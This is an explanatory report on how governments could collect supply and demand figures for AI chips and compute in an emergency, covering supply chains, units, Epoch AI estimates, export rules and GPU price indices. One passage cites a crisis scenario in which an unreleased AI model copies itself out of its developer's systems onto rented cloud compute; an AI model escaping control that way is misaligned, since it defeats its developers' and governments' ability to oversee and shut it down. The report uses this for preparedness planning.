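# Reporting the supply of AI chips and computing power: how it could be done in an emergency, and whether it works with few suppliers

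## What would be counted, who would report it, and when would it be needed?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. The computing power they provide is called "compute", whether a company owns the hardware or rents time on it. In supply-side reporting, the businesses that design, make, sell or rent out compute report on it, rather than those that use it.

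Regulators are interested in computing power largely because it depends on physical hardware that somebody has to build. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas AI hardware is detectable (thousands of chips in a power-hungry building), excludable (an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a supply chain that a few firms dominate. It says governments could use those properties to gain "visibility" into who is developing and using advanced AI, and one mechanism it sketches is an international register of chips. It also says that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That is about right for a single chip, but optimistic for millions of chips that have passed through half a dozen companies on the way to their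 users, because each company has only some of the information.

### From the designer to the rented server

Nvidia designed the H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, and had other firms build it. Only a few companies design AI chips at any scale. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, the five largest (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. A designer knows how many of each model it has ordered and sold, and who its direct buyers are. Nvidia publishes much less than that and does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI has to infer the mix from total revenue, prices and remarks to investors.

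TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, for nearly all the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Its customers include Google, Amazon and AMD. Huawei is the exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it builds its Ascend chips, about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, through a separate supply chain. TSMC depends in turn on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed for each designer before any buyer has a chip, but it has no commercial need to know who the buyer will be.

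High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, sits next to the die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. They can count the stacks they ship, but they can't calculate the number of chips without knowing how many stacks go to each chip model. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a think-tank report on export policy, says an H100 carries five stacks and its successor, the H200, carries six. Thirty million stacks would be enough for six million H100s or five million H200s.

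TSMC then joins the die and memory into a finished package, and specialist packaging and testing firms do similar work. The firms that do this step have the closest thing to a physical count of new chips. Server assemblers such as Supermicro mount the packages on boards and build the machines that data centres buy. They know how many machines they shipped and to what address, though the address can be false. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that Taiwan had indicted nine people over the smuggling of Supermicro servers to China. Epoch AI's overview gives no market shares for packaging or server assembly, so it is harder to say how few firms do either step.

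Data-centre owners know whether chips have arrived, where they are and whether they are switched on, which nobody further up the supply chain can know for certain. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Officials have had most trouble with the owners of the remaining 29%. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Its purchases drew US scrutiny over possible diversion to China, which Megaspeed denies. The same article mentions reports that US authorities hid trackers in some chip shipments, which they would have had little reason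 to do if they could rely on sellers and buyers to say where chips end up.

The last party in the chain is the customer who rents computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, yet it would barely appear on a list of chip owners. The cloud company knows which account is using its machines, but it may not know who ultimately owns the account holder, and the account holder may be renting for someone else.

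A rule that required reports only of sales to customers would miss most of Google's TPUs, which Google designs, buys through supply partners such as Broadcom, and puts in its own data centres. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chips and computing capacity can also move from internal to outside use. Epoch AI's shipments database, *AI Chip Sales*, anticipates TPU sales to outside customers such as Anthropic from 2026, and SpaceX now rents Anthropic and Google some of the capacity in data centres it built for its own AI work. A reporting duty would therefore hold up better if it applied to the chip itself, wherever it went, rather than to a type of sale.

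### Stock, flow and the units

The stock is all the chips in existence on a given date, and the flow is the chips added over a period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025 and that 2.7 times as much compute was installed that year as in 2024. A complete count on 1 January 2025 would have covered about a third of the compute that existed on 31 December. At that growth rate, even a three-month-old count would miss about a quarter of the current stock.

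Both quantities are hard to define exactly. Epoch AI's database tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, including some that are not yet running, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Retirements matter little for now because so much of the stock is new. The difference between delivered and running chips could matter a good deal in an emergency, because chips without electricity provide no computing power.

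Supply here means chips made and computing capacity on offer. Demand means what users would take if they could get it, including orders that nobody can fill. In a shortage, demand exceeds supply, so sales figures reflect what factories managed to produce and give little indication of how much more buyers wanted. The recent market has looked like this. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the mismatch between memory supply and demand the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry.

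Counting chips, the obvious way to measure either stock or flow, is misleading. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Two units account for differences in chips' computing power.

One possible unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's computing power relative to an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

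The other is total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules use. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted TPP in October 2023. Exporters had complained that the previous measure relied on the word "operations", which the rules did not define and the industry used inconsistently. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS agreed that the earlier calculation was ambiguous. For a group of chips, license applicants add up the TPP of each one, according to the instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces from the US regulations.

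The conversion between the two units takes a few lines. Nvidia's datasheet gives the standard H100 (the SXM version) 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk refers to sparsity, a technique that exploits zeros in a model's numbers and which, by Nvidia's own account, doubles performance. The ordinary, "dense" figure is half as large:

- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second
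- 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP
- 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for renting compute to Chinese and certain other companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, or roughly 16,000 TPP each. This is close to a figure from January 2025, when an adviser quoted in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* equated 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 each. Using 16 bits instead of 8 doesn't change the H100's TPP, because the chip does half as many operations at twice the bit length. But TPP does differ between versions of the H100. Nvidia also sells a slower plug-in card, which has about 12,100 TPP by the same calculation, so about 990 of them would reach 12 million. A report that said only "H100"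 would not show which version was meant.

Neither unit captures memory or networking. The H100 and H200 have the same processing performance, and so the same TPP, yet the H200 runs finished models better because it has more and faster memory, as IFP points out. A thousand chips wired tightly together can train a model that a thousand scattered ones practically cannot, though their total TPP is the same. These omissions can change estimates of growth. On an Epoch AI index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to raw speed, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for plain compute. Neither unit measures utilisation either, so 750 idle chips have the same TPP as 750 busy ones.

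It therefore makes sense to collect exact product names and quantities and convert them to a common unit afterwards. An agency can then recalculate the total when a better unit is available, which it couldn't do if it had received only a total in H100-equivalents.

### When the numbers would matter

A capability emergency is a period in which a sudden rise in what AI systems can do forces governments to decide within days or weeks. The term has no settled legal meaning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that would qualify, in which an unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud compute. Officials would have to know who could detect it, which agency was in charge, and what powers would let them reach the compute provider and order a shutdown. In a pilot exercise, the team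 rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, against a range of such scenarios. They judged that most of them could not be ready in time without preparation, but say these results are tentative. For chip counts, their conclusion is hard to doubt, because the records are held by dozens of companies in several countries and no agency could assemble them in a week without preparation.

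The Kimi K3 case is a real but milder example. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained this model partly on the outputs of US models, a technique called distillation, using Nvidia-equipped servers in Thailand. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the episode was one of the driving forces behind a new export rule. Until then, export controls had applied to shipments, so Chinese companies could rent time on chips that they could not buy. The rule came out on 16 November, about four months after the allegation. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters had reported four days earlier that Chinese AI companies were trying to lock in capacity abroad before the rule arrived. Nobody declared an emergency, and Washington took months to respond, but it needed the same facts that it would need in a faster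 crisis: how many advanced chips were in Thailand and its neighbours, who owned them and who was renting them.

Five questions would come up in almost any such crisis, from officials and from the public.

| Question | Best-placed companies | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute exists? | Chip designers, from cumulative shipments | Which chips have failed or gone out of service |
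| Where is it? | Data-centre owners | Designers and assemblers know the first delivery address, and resale or smuggling can make it worthless |
| Who controls it? | Owners for the hardware, cloud companies for the tenants | Who stands behind a tenant |
| How fast is it growing? | Foundry, memory makers, packagers, designers | When delivered chips will have power and start work |
| How much is free? | Cloud companies and the largest users | What their competitors have spare |

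Outsiders can make a fair attempt at the first and fourth questions. A public estimate put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Outsiders are much worse at locating chips when somebody has a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Production and sales records don't show how much capacity is free, and that amount changes by the hour.

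Confidential reports go to a government agency and can identify the parties. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an example in the November 2026 rule. Sellers can ship advanced chips to US-headquartered companies in five named countries without a licence if they report monthly on the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so officials may not learn of a sale on the 2nd for four weeks. That delay is tolerable for enforcing export law but slow for an emergency that lasts days.

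Public reporting means figures that anyone can read. Its audience needs less detail, such as totals, national shares, the rate of growth and some indication of how tight supply is. Investors, electricity planners, researchers and other governments could all use these figures, and they now rely on estimates whose 90% intervals mostly span a factor of about two. A government could collect everything in confidence and publish either nothing or only a rounded total. Sastry and colleagues counted leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of any scheme of this kind, and even a total can reveal a lot about one company's business when that company accounts for two-thirds of it.

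## How much can outsiders already work out about AI chip supply?

Chip companies regularly report their revenue to investors but only occasionally report how many chips they ship, so public estimates of supply start from revenue. Epoch AI makes the most detailed estimates, and anyone with Nvidia's accounts can follow its estimate for Nvidia step by step.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI begins with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from its data-centre business. Nvidia splits this into networking (the cables and switches that join chips together) and compute, which includes the chips. In the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total. Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware, because a little of it came from software and rented cloud capacity.

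Epoch AI then estimates the split among chip models, mostly from executives' remarks to investors. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200), brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the next quarter. For the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China, Epoch AI infers a share of about 13%, mostly from China's share of Nvidia's sales.

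Outsiders' estimates are weakest on prices. Nvidia's customers mostly use Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and analysts estimate that a rack of the early version costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Some of that money pays for networking, which Nvidia books separately, and some goes to other companies that assemble the servers. After allowing for both, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, but concedes that the width of this range is "somewhat unprincipled".

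Here is the calculation for Blackwell in the quarter to January 2025, with a hardware share of 97% and a price of $37,000, near the middle of the range:

- $11.0 billion × 0.97 ≈ $10.7 billion of hardware
- $10.7 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 290,000 chips
- 290,000 × 65/91 ≈ 207,000 chips in October to December 2024

The last line converts the count from Nvidia's fiscal quarter to the calendar quarter, since only 65 of the fiscal quarter's 91 days fell before New Year. The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's database gives about 201,000 for the same three months. That figure is the median result of a simulation that draws prices and revenue shares at random from their ranges, so a small difference is unsurprising.

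The estimate depends mostly on the assumed price per chip. At $33,000 each, the same hardware revenue would mean about 324,000 chips over the fiscal quarter, and at $42,000, about 255,000. Converting from fiscal to calendar periods adds another error because it assumes that Nvidia sold chips at a constant rate. Blackwell had only just started shipping and sales were climbing fast, so the conversion probably assigns too many chips to 2024 and too few to January 2025.

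### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many chips the company had shipped through October, leaving out China. He gave four million Hoppers and six million Blackwells. The second number needs halving: a Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang was counting each piece as a GPU. Epoch AI compared the disclosure with its model:

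| | Model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The combined count is very close, partly because the two errors cancel. Epoch AI suggests it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, set its Blackwell prices slightly too high, or missed sales of cheaper Blackwell variants. The error in computing power is larger than 2%, because the model undercounts Blackwell, the more powerful chip.

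The Hopper result is also less of an independent test than it looks. According to Epoch AI's change log, the team found a bug in January 2026 that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. That was a reasonable use of new evidence, but it means the match with Nvidia's figure isn't strong evidence that the method works. Epoch AI records no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% shortfall is probably the better guide to the method's accuracy when there is no disclosed figure to adjust to.

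Huang's figures have problems too. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI's revenue split implies about $126 billion, or closer to $30,000 a chip. Rounding and sales of servers and lower-end chips could explain some of the gap. Because he left out China, his figures can't be used to check the H20 estimates. Epoch AI's four quarterly figures for 2024 add up to about 963,000 H20s, close to the analysts' estimate of one million reported by Reuters. But Epoch AI cites the same Reuters report among its evidence on H20 prices, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

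Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports compute revenue every quarter, its executives discuss particular chips, and many analysts track its prices. If the method can be off by 15% for Nvidia, outsiders shouldn't expect it to do much better for chips whose makers disclose nothing.

### Where companies disclose less

Amazon's chips are harder for outsiders to count. It designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres, so its accounts show no chip sales. Epoch AI started from two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then had to guess what fraction of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at the two sites (70% to 85%) and what fraction of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60% to 90%). The midpoints of these ranges imply a total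 of about 1.7 million chips, but Epoch AI's published estimate, from January 2026, was about 2.5 million.

A month later Amazon said that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million. The January estimate of 2.5 million was therefore about 1.8 times too high, and Epoch AI cut it. The database's usual interval, about 1.5 times either way, would not have included 1.4 million. The team had also written in the database that it was "relatively confident" of a total above two million.

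A forecast based on data from further up the supply chain did better. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used allocations of packaging capacity at TSMC to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, thought 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Together, those figures imply just under 1.4 million chips over the two years. This is a single case, and the forecast may have been lucky, but it suggests that records from the packaging stage are worth having.

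Google's TPUs fall between Nvidia's chips and Amazon's in how much outsiders can work out. Google publishes no volumes, but it buys the chips through Broadcom, which reported almost exactly $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. Broadcom's management attributed about 65% of that, or $13 billion, to custom AI chips, and analysts estimate that Google accounted for roughly $12 billion of that. Few chip prices are reported, so to convert this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates a price by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price as profit, Google pays $12,500 per chip. If it keeps 50%, Google pays $10,000, and the same spending buys a quarter more chips.

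The mix of models also matters, since the median price runs from $2,700 for a v5e to $12,000 for a v7. In January 2026, on expert advice, the team assumed that Google switches to each new generation faster than previously thought. Although nothing had changed at Google, the team's estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, according to Epoch AI.

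Google's share was easier to isolate in 2024, when Broadcom's two main customers for custom chips were Google and Meta. Meta's spending of about $987 million was public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. By September 2026 Broadcom was also delivering TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had also begun shipping a new TPU, the 8i, so outsiders have another unknown price to estimate. There is also more revenue to divide among customers. TIKR, an investment-data site, puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue at $16.7 billion for a single quarter, over four-fifths of the total for fiscal 2025.

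Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it has to choose among others' estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, though it may have meant only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis shows its work in more detail. Its range for computing power, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, looks narrow given that the sources differ by a factor of four.

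Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, shows how little a company needs to disclose for outsiders to make a firmer estimate. It reported selling 117,436 units in its 2025 annual report. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, which it estimated from that segment's revenue, and arrived at roughly 110,000 AI accelerators. Because Epoch AI did not have to guess at prices or at a customer's share of revenue, this count is firmer than the one the public has for Google.

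How much these errors matter depends on the question. Amazon's missing 1.1 million chips were equal to only about 730,000 H100s, under 4% of the world total, so leaving them out makes little difference to an estimate of how much compute exists, but it would have badly misled anyone trying to work out how much was available to Anthropic.

### The world total and the national shares

Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that the chip designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It leaves out chips from Microsoft, Meta, Intel and several start-ups, which it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's stock. It bases this partly on the reasonable but untestable assumption that people would have noticed a supplier as large as AMD.

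Voronoi's chart *Ranked* gives each supplier's share of the H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia had 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total, and Google had 976,000, or about 22%. AMD and Amazon had about 5% each, and Huawei had 3%. Google's volume had roughly doubled by the third quarter of 2026, to the 2 million H100-equivalents that Broadcom shipped.

In an October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew by a factor of about six. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

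The suppliers in Voronoi's chart shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A fairly crude extrapolation of the growth rate gives about 22 million more over the first three quarters of 2026, and a world stock above 40 million by the end of September.

None of this shows which countries the chips went to. Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer in October 2026 to track that, combining customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Domestic production matters a good deal for the Chinese figure, because customs records don't capture chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on rated speed, according to Epoch AI's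 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Customs records are useful because importers and exporters must file them, and two countries usually record the same shipment. Their major drawback is that the product codes are too broad to identify AI hardware. Taiwan's goods exports to the United States rose from $111.3 billion in 2024 to $198.2 billion in 2025, and AI servers explain much of the increase. But those servers come under code 84, which, as Tom's Hardware points out, also covers PCs and nuclear reactors. World Trade Atlas, a site that charts trade data, warns that even the detailed codes for processors and computers cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. The records also give values, so an analyst who wants to estimate computing power must again assume a price.

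Customs data is more reliable for estimating a country's share of chips than its number of chips, because an error in the assumed price affects every importer in roughly the same way. But the shares only show where hardware was legally delivered. A server smuggled from Malaysia to China stays in the records as a Malaysian import, and so do chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents.

### Signals from factories and buildings

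Companies listed in Taiwan, including TSMC and many of the firms that assemble AI servers, publish their revenue every month. Outsiders can therefore see a sudden rise in server makers' revenue within weeks, without waiting for quarterly accounts. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* recommends these filings because the Taiwanese market sorts companies into 33 industries, with eight subcategories for electronics alone. But each company is classified by its main business, and TSMC's monthly figure combines AI chips with phone and PC processors and doesn't name customers. The filings can help outsiders notice a change in output, but they are a poor way to count chips.

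Epoch AI has also estimated how much of the world's advanced chip-making, memory and packaging capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. These figures precede deliveries, because a wafer takes months to become an installed chip and some finished chips sit in inventory first.

Analysts can also estimate the number of chips at the other end of the supply chain, in data centres. A large AI data centre is hard to hide from a satellite, and its cooling equipment, power lines and construction permits indicate how much electricity it can use and therefore roughly how many chips it can run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a dataset that Epoch AI researchers (2025) built from public information, covers more than 500 systems. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since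 August 2024. The method also works in China, at least for known sites. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's estimate for a single site typically allows for an error of 1.5 times in either direction, and it expects the true figure to fall outside that range one time in five. It estimated 714,000 Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana site in December 2025, when Amazon's latest firm number, from two months earlier, was "nearly" 500,000. Adding up known sites gives only a minimum for a country, because the count misses small, leased and secret sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason. It also left China out of its chart of planned expansion.

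### What a compulsory report would add

Outsiders cannot track most chips after the first sale, so Epoch AI uses assumptions to estimate who owns them. It assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium to Amazon and all of Huawei's Ascends to Chinese customers as a group, and it extends estimates of AMD's buyers from 2024 into 2025. These assumptions are sensible defaults, but they cannot detect resales because they don't follow individual chips. Evidence of smuggling comes largely from indictments and journalism, as Epoch AI explains, so it tends to appear long after the chips have moved. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, concluded that smuggling was probably extensive enough to undermine US export controls significantly. The paper drafted additions to the export rules that would require notifications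 about AI chips.

It is harder for outsiders to work out who uses AI chips than who owns them. To estimate what OpenAI runs, Epoch AI starts with the electrical capacity of its data centres and assumes that they contain Nvidia's chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's sales several months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example in which OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. The method assigns 60 megawatts to H100s, enough for 40,000 of them, and 40 megawatts to A100s, enough for another 40,000. If OpenAI had bought only H100s, it would have about 67,000 of them and a good deal more computing power. Epoch AI makes such estimates for only five AI developers, and outsiders rely on press reports to learn what everyone else is renting.

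Outsiders also lack figures for the current quarter. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia's latest accounts covered the three months to July, so they did not yet include any sales of its new Rubin chips, which had already begun to ship. When Epoch AI needed a figure for the end of 2025 before the accounts were out, it extended past growth by one more quarter. That method is fine for charting long-run trends, but using it in an emergency would mean assuming that nothing unusual had happened.

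A compulsory report would therefore add the least to what is known about Nvidia's worldwide total, which gets the most public attention. Outsiders can already estimate that total to within perhaps 10% or 15%, and Nvidia has sometimes chosen to publish it. For Google and Amazon, reporting units shipped by model would take only a few lines in a form and would remove errors that have been as high as 80%. There is no good public substitute for reports on buyers, locations and tenants, which are probably what officials would want to know about first. Officials would also get the information sooner, since a chip designer can see last week's shipments while outsiders wait months for the company's accounts.

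The form would have to be stricter than the disclosures companies have volunteered so far. The six million GPUs that Huang cited were three million chips by the usual count. Amazon said that its chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running. A US or EU reporting law would not cover the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, so officials would still have to rely on estimates as far apart as 200,000 and 800,000 chips.

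## How can demand for compute be measured?

Supply leaves physical traces such as wafers, packages and buildings, but unmet demand often leaves no record. For example, a factory that can make only 500 chips a month will sell 500 whether its customers want 600 or 5,000.

Rented computing power has the same problem. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) describes a test that ran up a $4,000 bill on a commercial cloud while the team waited for machines that never came. The cloud company's accounts would show $4,000 of revenue, but not the cluster the customer had wanted.

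Demand also depends on price. A company that would rent 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour might want only 40,000 at $6, so a claim that demand is some multiple of supply is incomplete without a price.

### Orders and the bullwhip effect

Demand can be estimated from orders instead of sales, including the backlog of orders a supplier has accepted but not yet filled. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for the company's most advanced production was about three times what it could make. But suppliers learn about demand mostly from what their customers request, and customers who expect rationing have good reason to request more than they need.

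Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed this over-ordering in 1997 as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a company is from the final customer. Suppose ten buyers each need and order 100 chips, but the supplier can make only 500 and divides them in proportion to orders. Each buyer gets 50. Next time, each orders 200, expecting to receive half.

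| Round | Each buyer needs | Each buyer orders | Total orders | Chips made | Each buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 2,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 400 | 4,000 | 500 | 50 |

Reported demand doubles in the second round and again in the third, while need stays at 1,000 chips. Nobody gains from this, but no buyer can safely stop raising its orders. A buyer that still ordered 100 in the second round, while the other nine ordered 200, would get only 26 chips. If the supplier expanded to 1,000 chips after the third round, every buyer would have what it needed and would try to cancel the other 300 it had on order. The supplier would lose three-quarters of its orders, although need had not changed.

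CNAS reports that after the Covid-19 pandemic, chip buyers double-booked to make sure of getting enough, and manufacturers that had expanded to meet those orders were left with idle capacity and heavy losses. TSMC and the big memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as AI spending was rising fast. CNAS argues that this caution contributed directly to the 2026 shortage. If so, bad demand data in one shortage helped to cause the next, and it is easy to see why the US government asked chip companies for supply data in 2021.

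Orders can also understate need. A company that expects to run out of electricity won't order chips it can't power. Small research groups may never order because, as Sochat and Milroy point out, they can't afford the large advance reservations that cloud companies now favour.

### Waiting times and long contracts

When buyers order more chips than they need, delivery times overstate demand just as order totals do, even though they look more objective. A supplier that has 4,000 chips on order and produces 500 a month will quote eight months, even if the chips buyers really need would take only two months to supply. Delivery times can also lengthen when a factory breaks down, even if demand hasn't changed.

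Bookings are more informative when customers have to sign a contract for finished capacity. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), customers in spring 2026 had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online before August or September. When the firm looked for a small cluster of 64 Hopper GPUs, half the providers it asked had sold out.

A long-term purchase commitment is more credible than an order because the buyer risks money. SemiAnalysis describes four- and five-year rental contracts in which AI developers take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, and says some now pay more than 20% up front. These contracts indicate what developers expect to need over several years, which may be quite different from what they are short of this month. They are also easy to count twice. Commonly, a large cloud company such as Microsoft rents capacity from a "neocloud" (a smaller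 company that mainly rents out GPUs) and then rents it on to an AI developer. Fifty megawatts is about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so adding up both contracts for the same 50 megawatts would give 48,000.

### Busy chips and rationed users

Utilisation is the share of capacity in use. For GPUs rented by the hour, SemiAnalysis considers it the best fast-moving indicator of demand, and better than price, because providers seldom change their fixed hourly rates. But once a data centre or production line is full, utilisation is the same however many customers are waiting, so it stops being informative when officials would most want it. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70% in early 2025 and at around 100% or slightly more from late that year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance.

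The definition of "in use" also matters. To a cloud company, a chip is in use if a customer is paying for it, even if the customer has left it idle. SemiAnalysis had heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters, which suggests that some had rented more capacity than they needed.

AI developers ration their own customers too. In March 2026, Anthropic changed the limits on its Claude subscriptions so that people used up their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time, but it did not change weekly allowances. This is decent evidence of a shortage at peak hours, though Anthropic may have had spare capacity at night. Rate limits are hard to turn into a statistic because each company sets its own and can change them for commercial reasons. A subscriber who pays a flat fee will also want more than a customer who pays per request. Counting refused requests wouldn't help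 much, since people try again after an error message, so one task can produce ten refusals.

Cloud companies hold a better record of unmet demand. Customers often have to apply for a quota before they can rent scarce GPUs, and Sochat and Milroy note that this leaves a record of the request and its outcome. The record is incomplete, because a company can grant a quota and still have no machines available. Customers can also apply to several clouds at once, so the same demand may be counted more than once.

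### Who tracks GPU rental prices?

A rental price is harder to inflate than an order, because somebody has to pay it. By December 2026 at least eight organisations had published GPU price indices or drafted methods for them. One reason is that futures, which are contracts that pay out according to a later price, need a trusted index to settle against. For their futures, CME Group (2026) chose indices from Silicon Data, which is backed by the trading firm DRW, and ICE (2026), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, chose those of Ornn. Compute Desk (2026) supplies the indices for futures on an exchange regulated in the EU. S&P Global Energy and Shanghai Metals Market covered older commodities before GPUs; the latter's market reviews include *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The others are SemiAnalysis, CF Benchmarks (*CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute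 Index*, 2026, a draft) and Sarı (*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, 2026).

| Compiler | What goes into the index |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Monthly survey of over 100 buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts |
| Ornn | Completed short-term ("spot") rentals |
| Silicon Data | On-demand rental rates |
| Compute Desk | Private deals for bulk, reserved capacity |
| S&P Global Energy | US prices for four Nvidia models, on-demand and interruptible |
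| CF Benchmarks | Posted prices from 15 smaller providers, without the largest clouds |
| Sarı | Posted prices from 75 providers |
| SMM | Chinese rental prices, in 19 indices |

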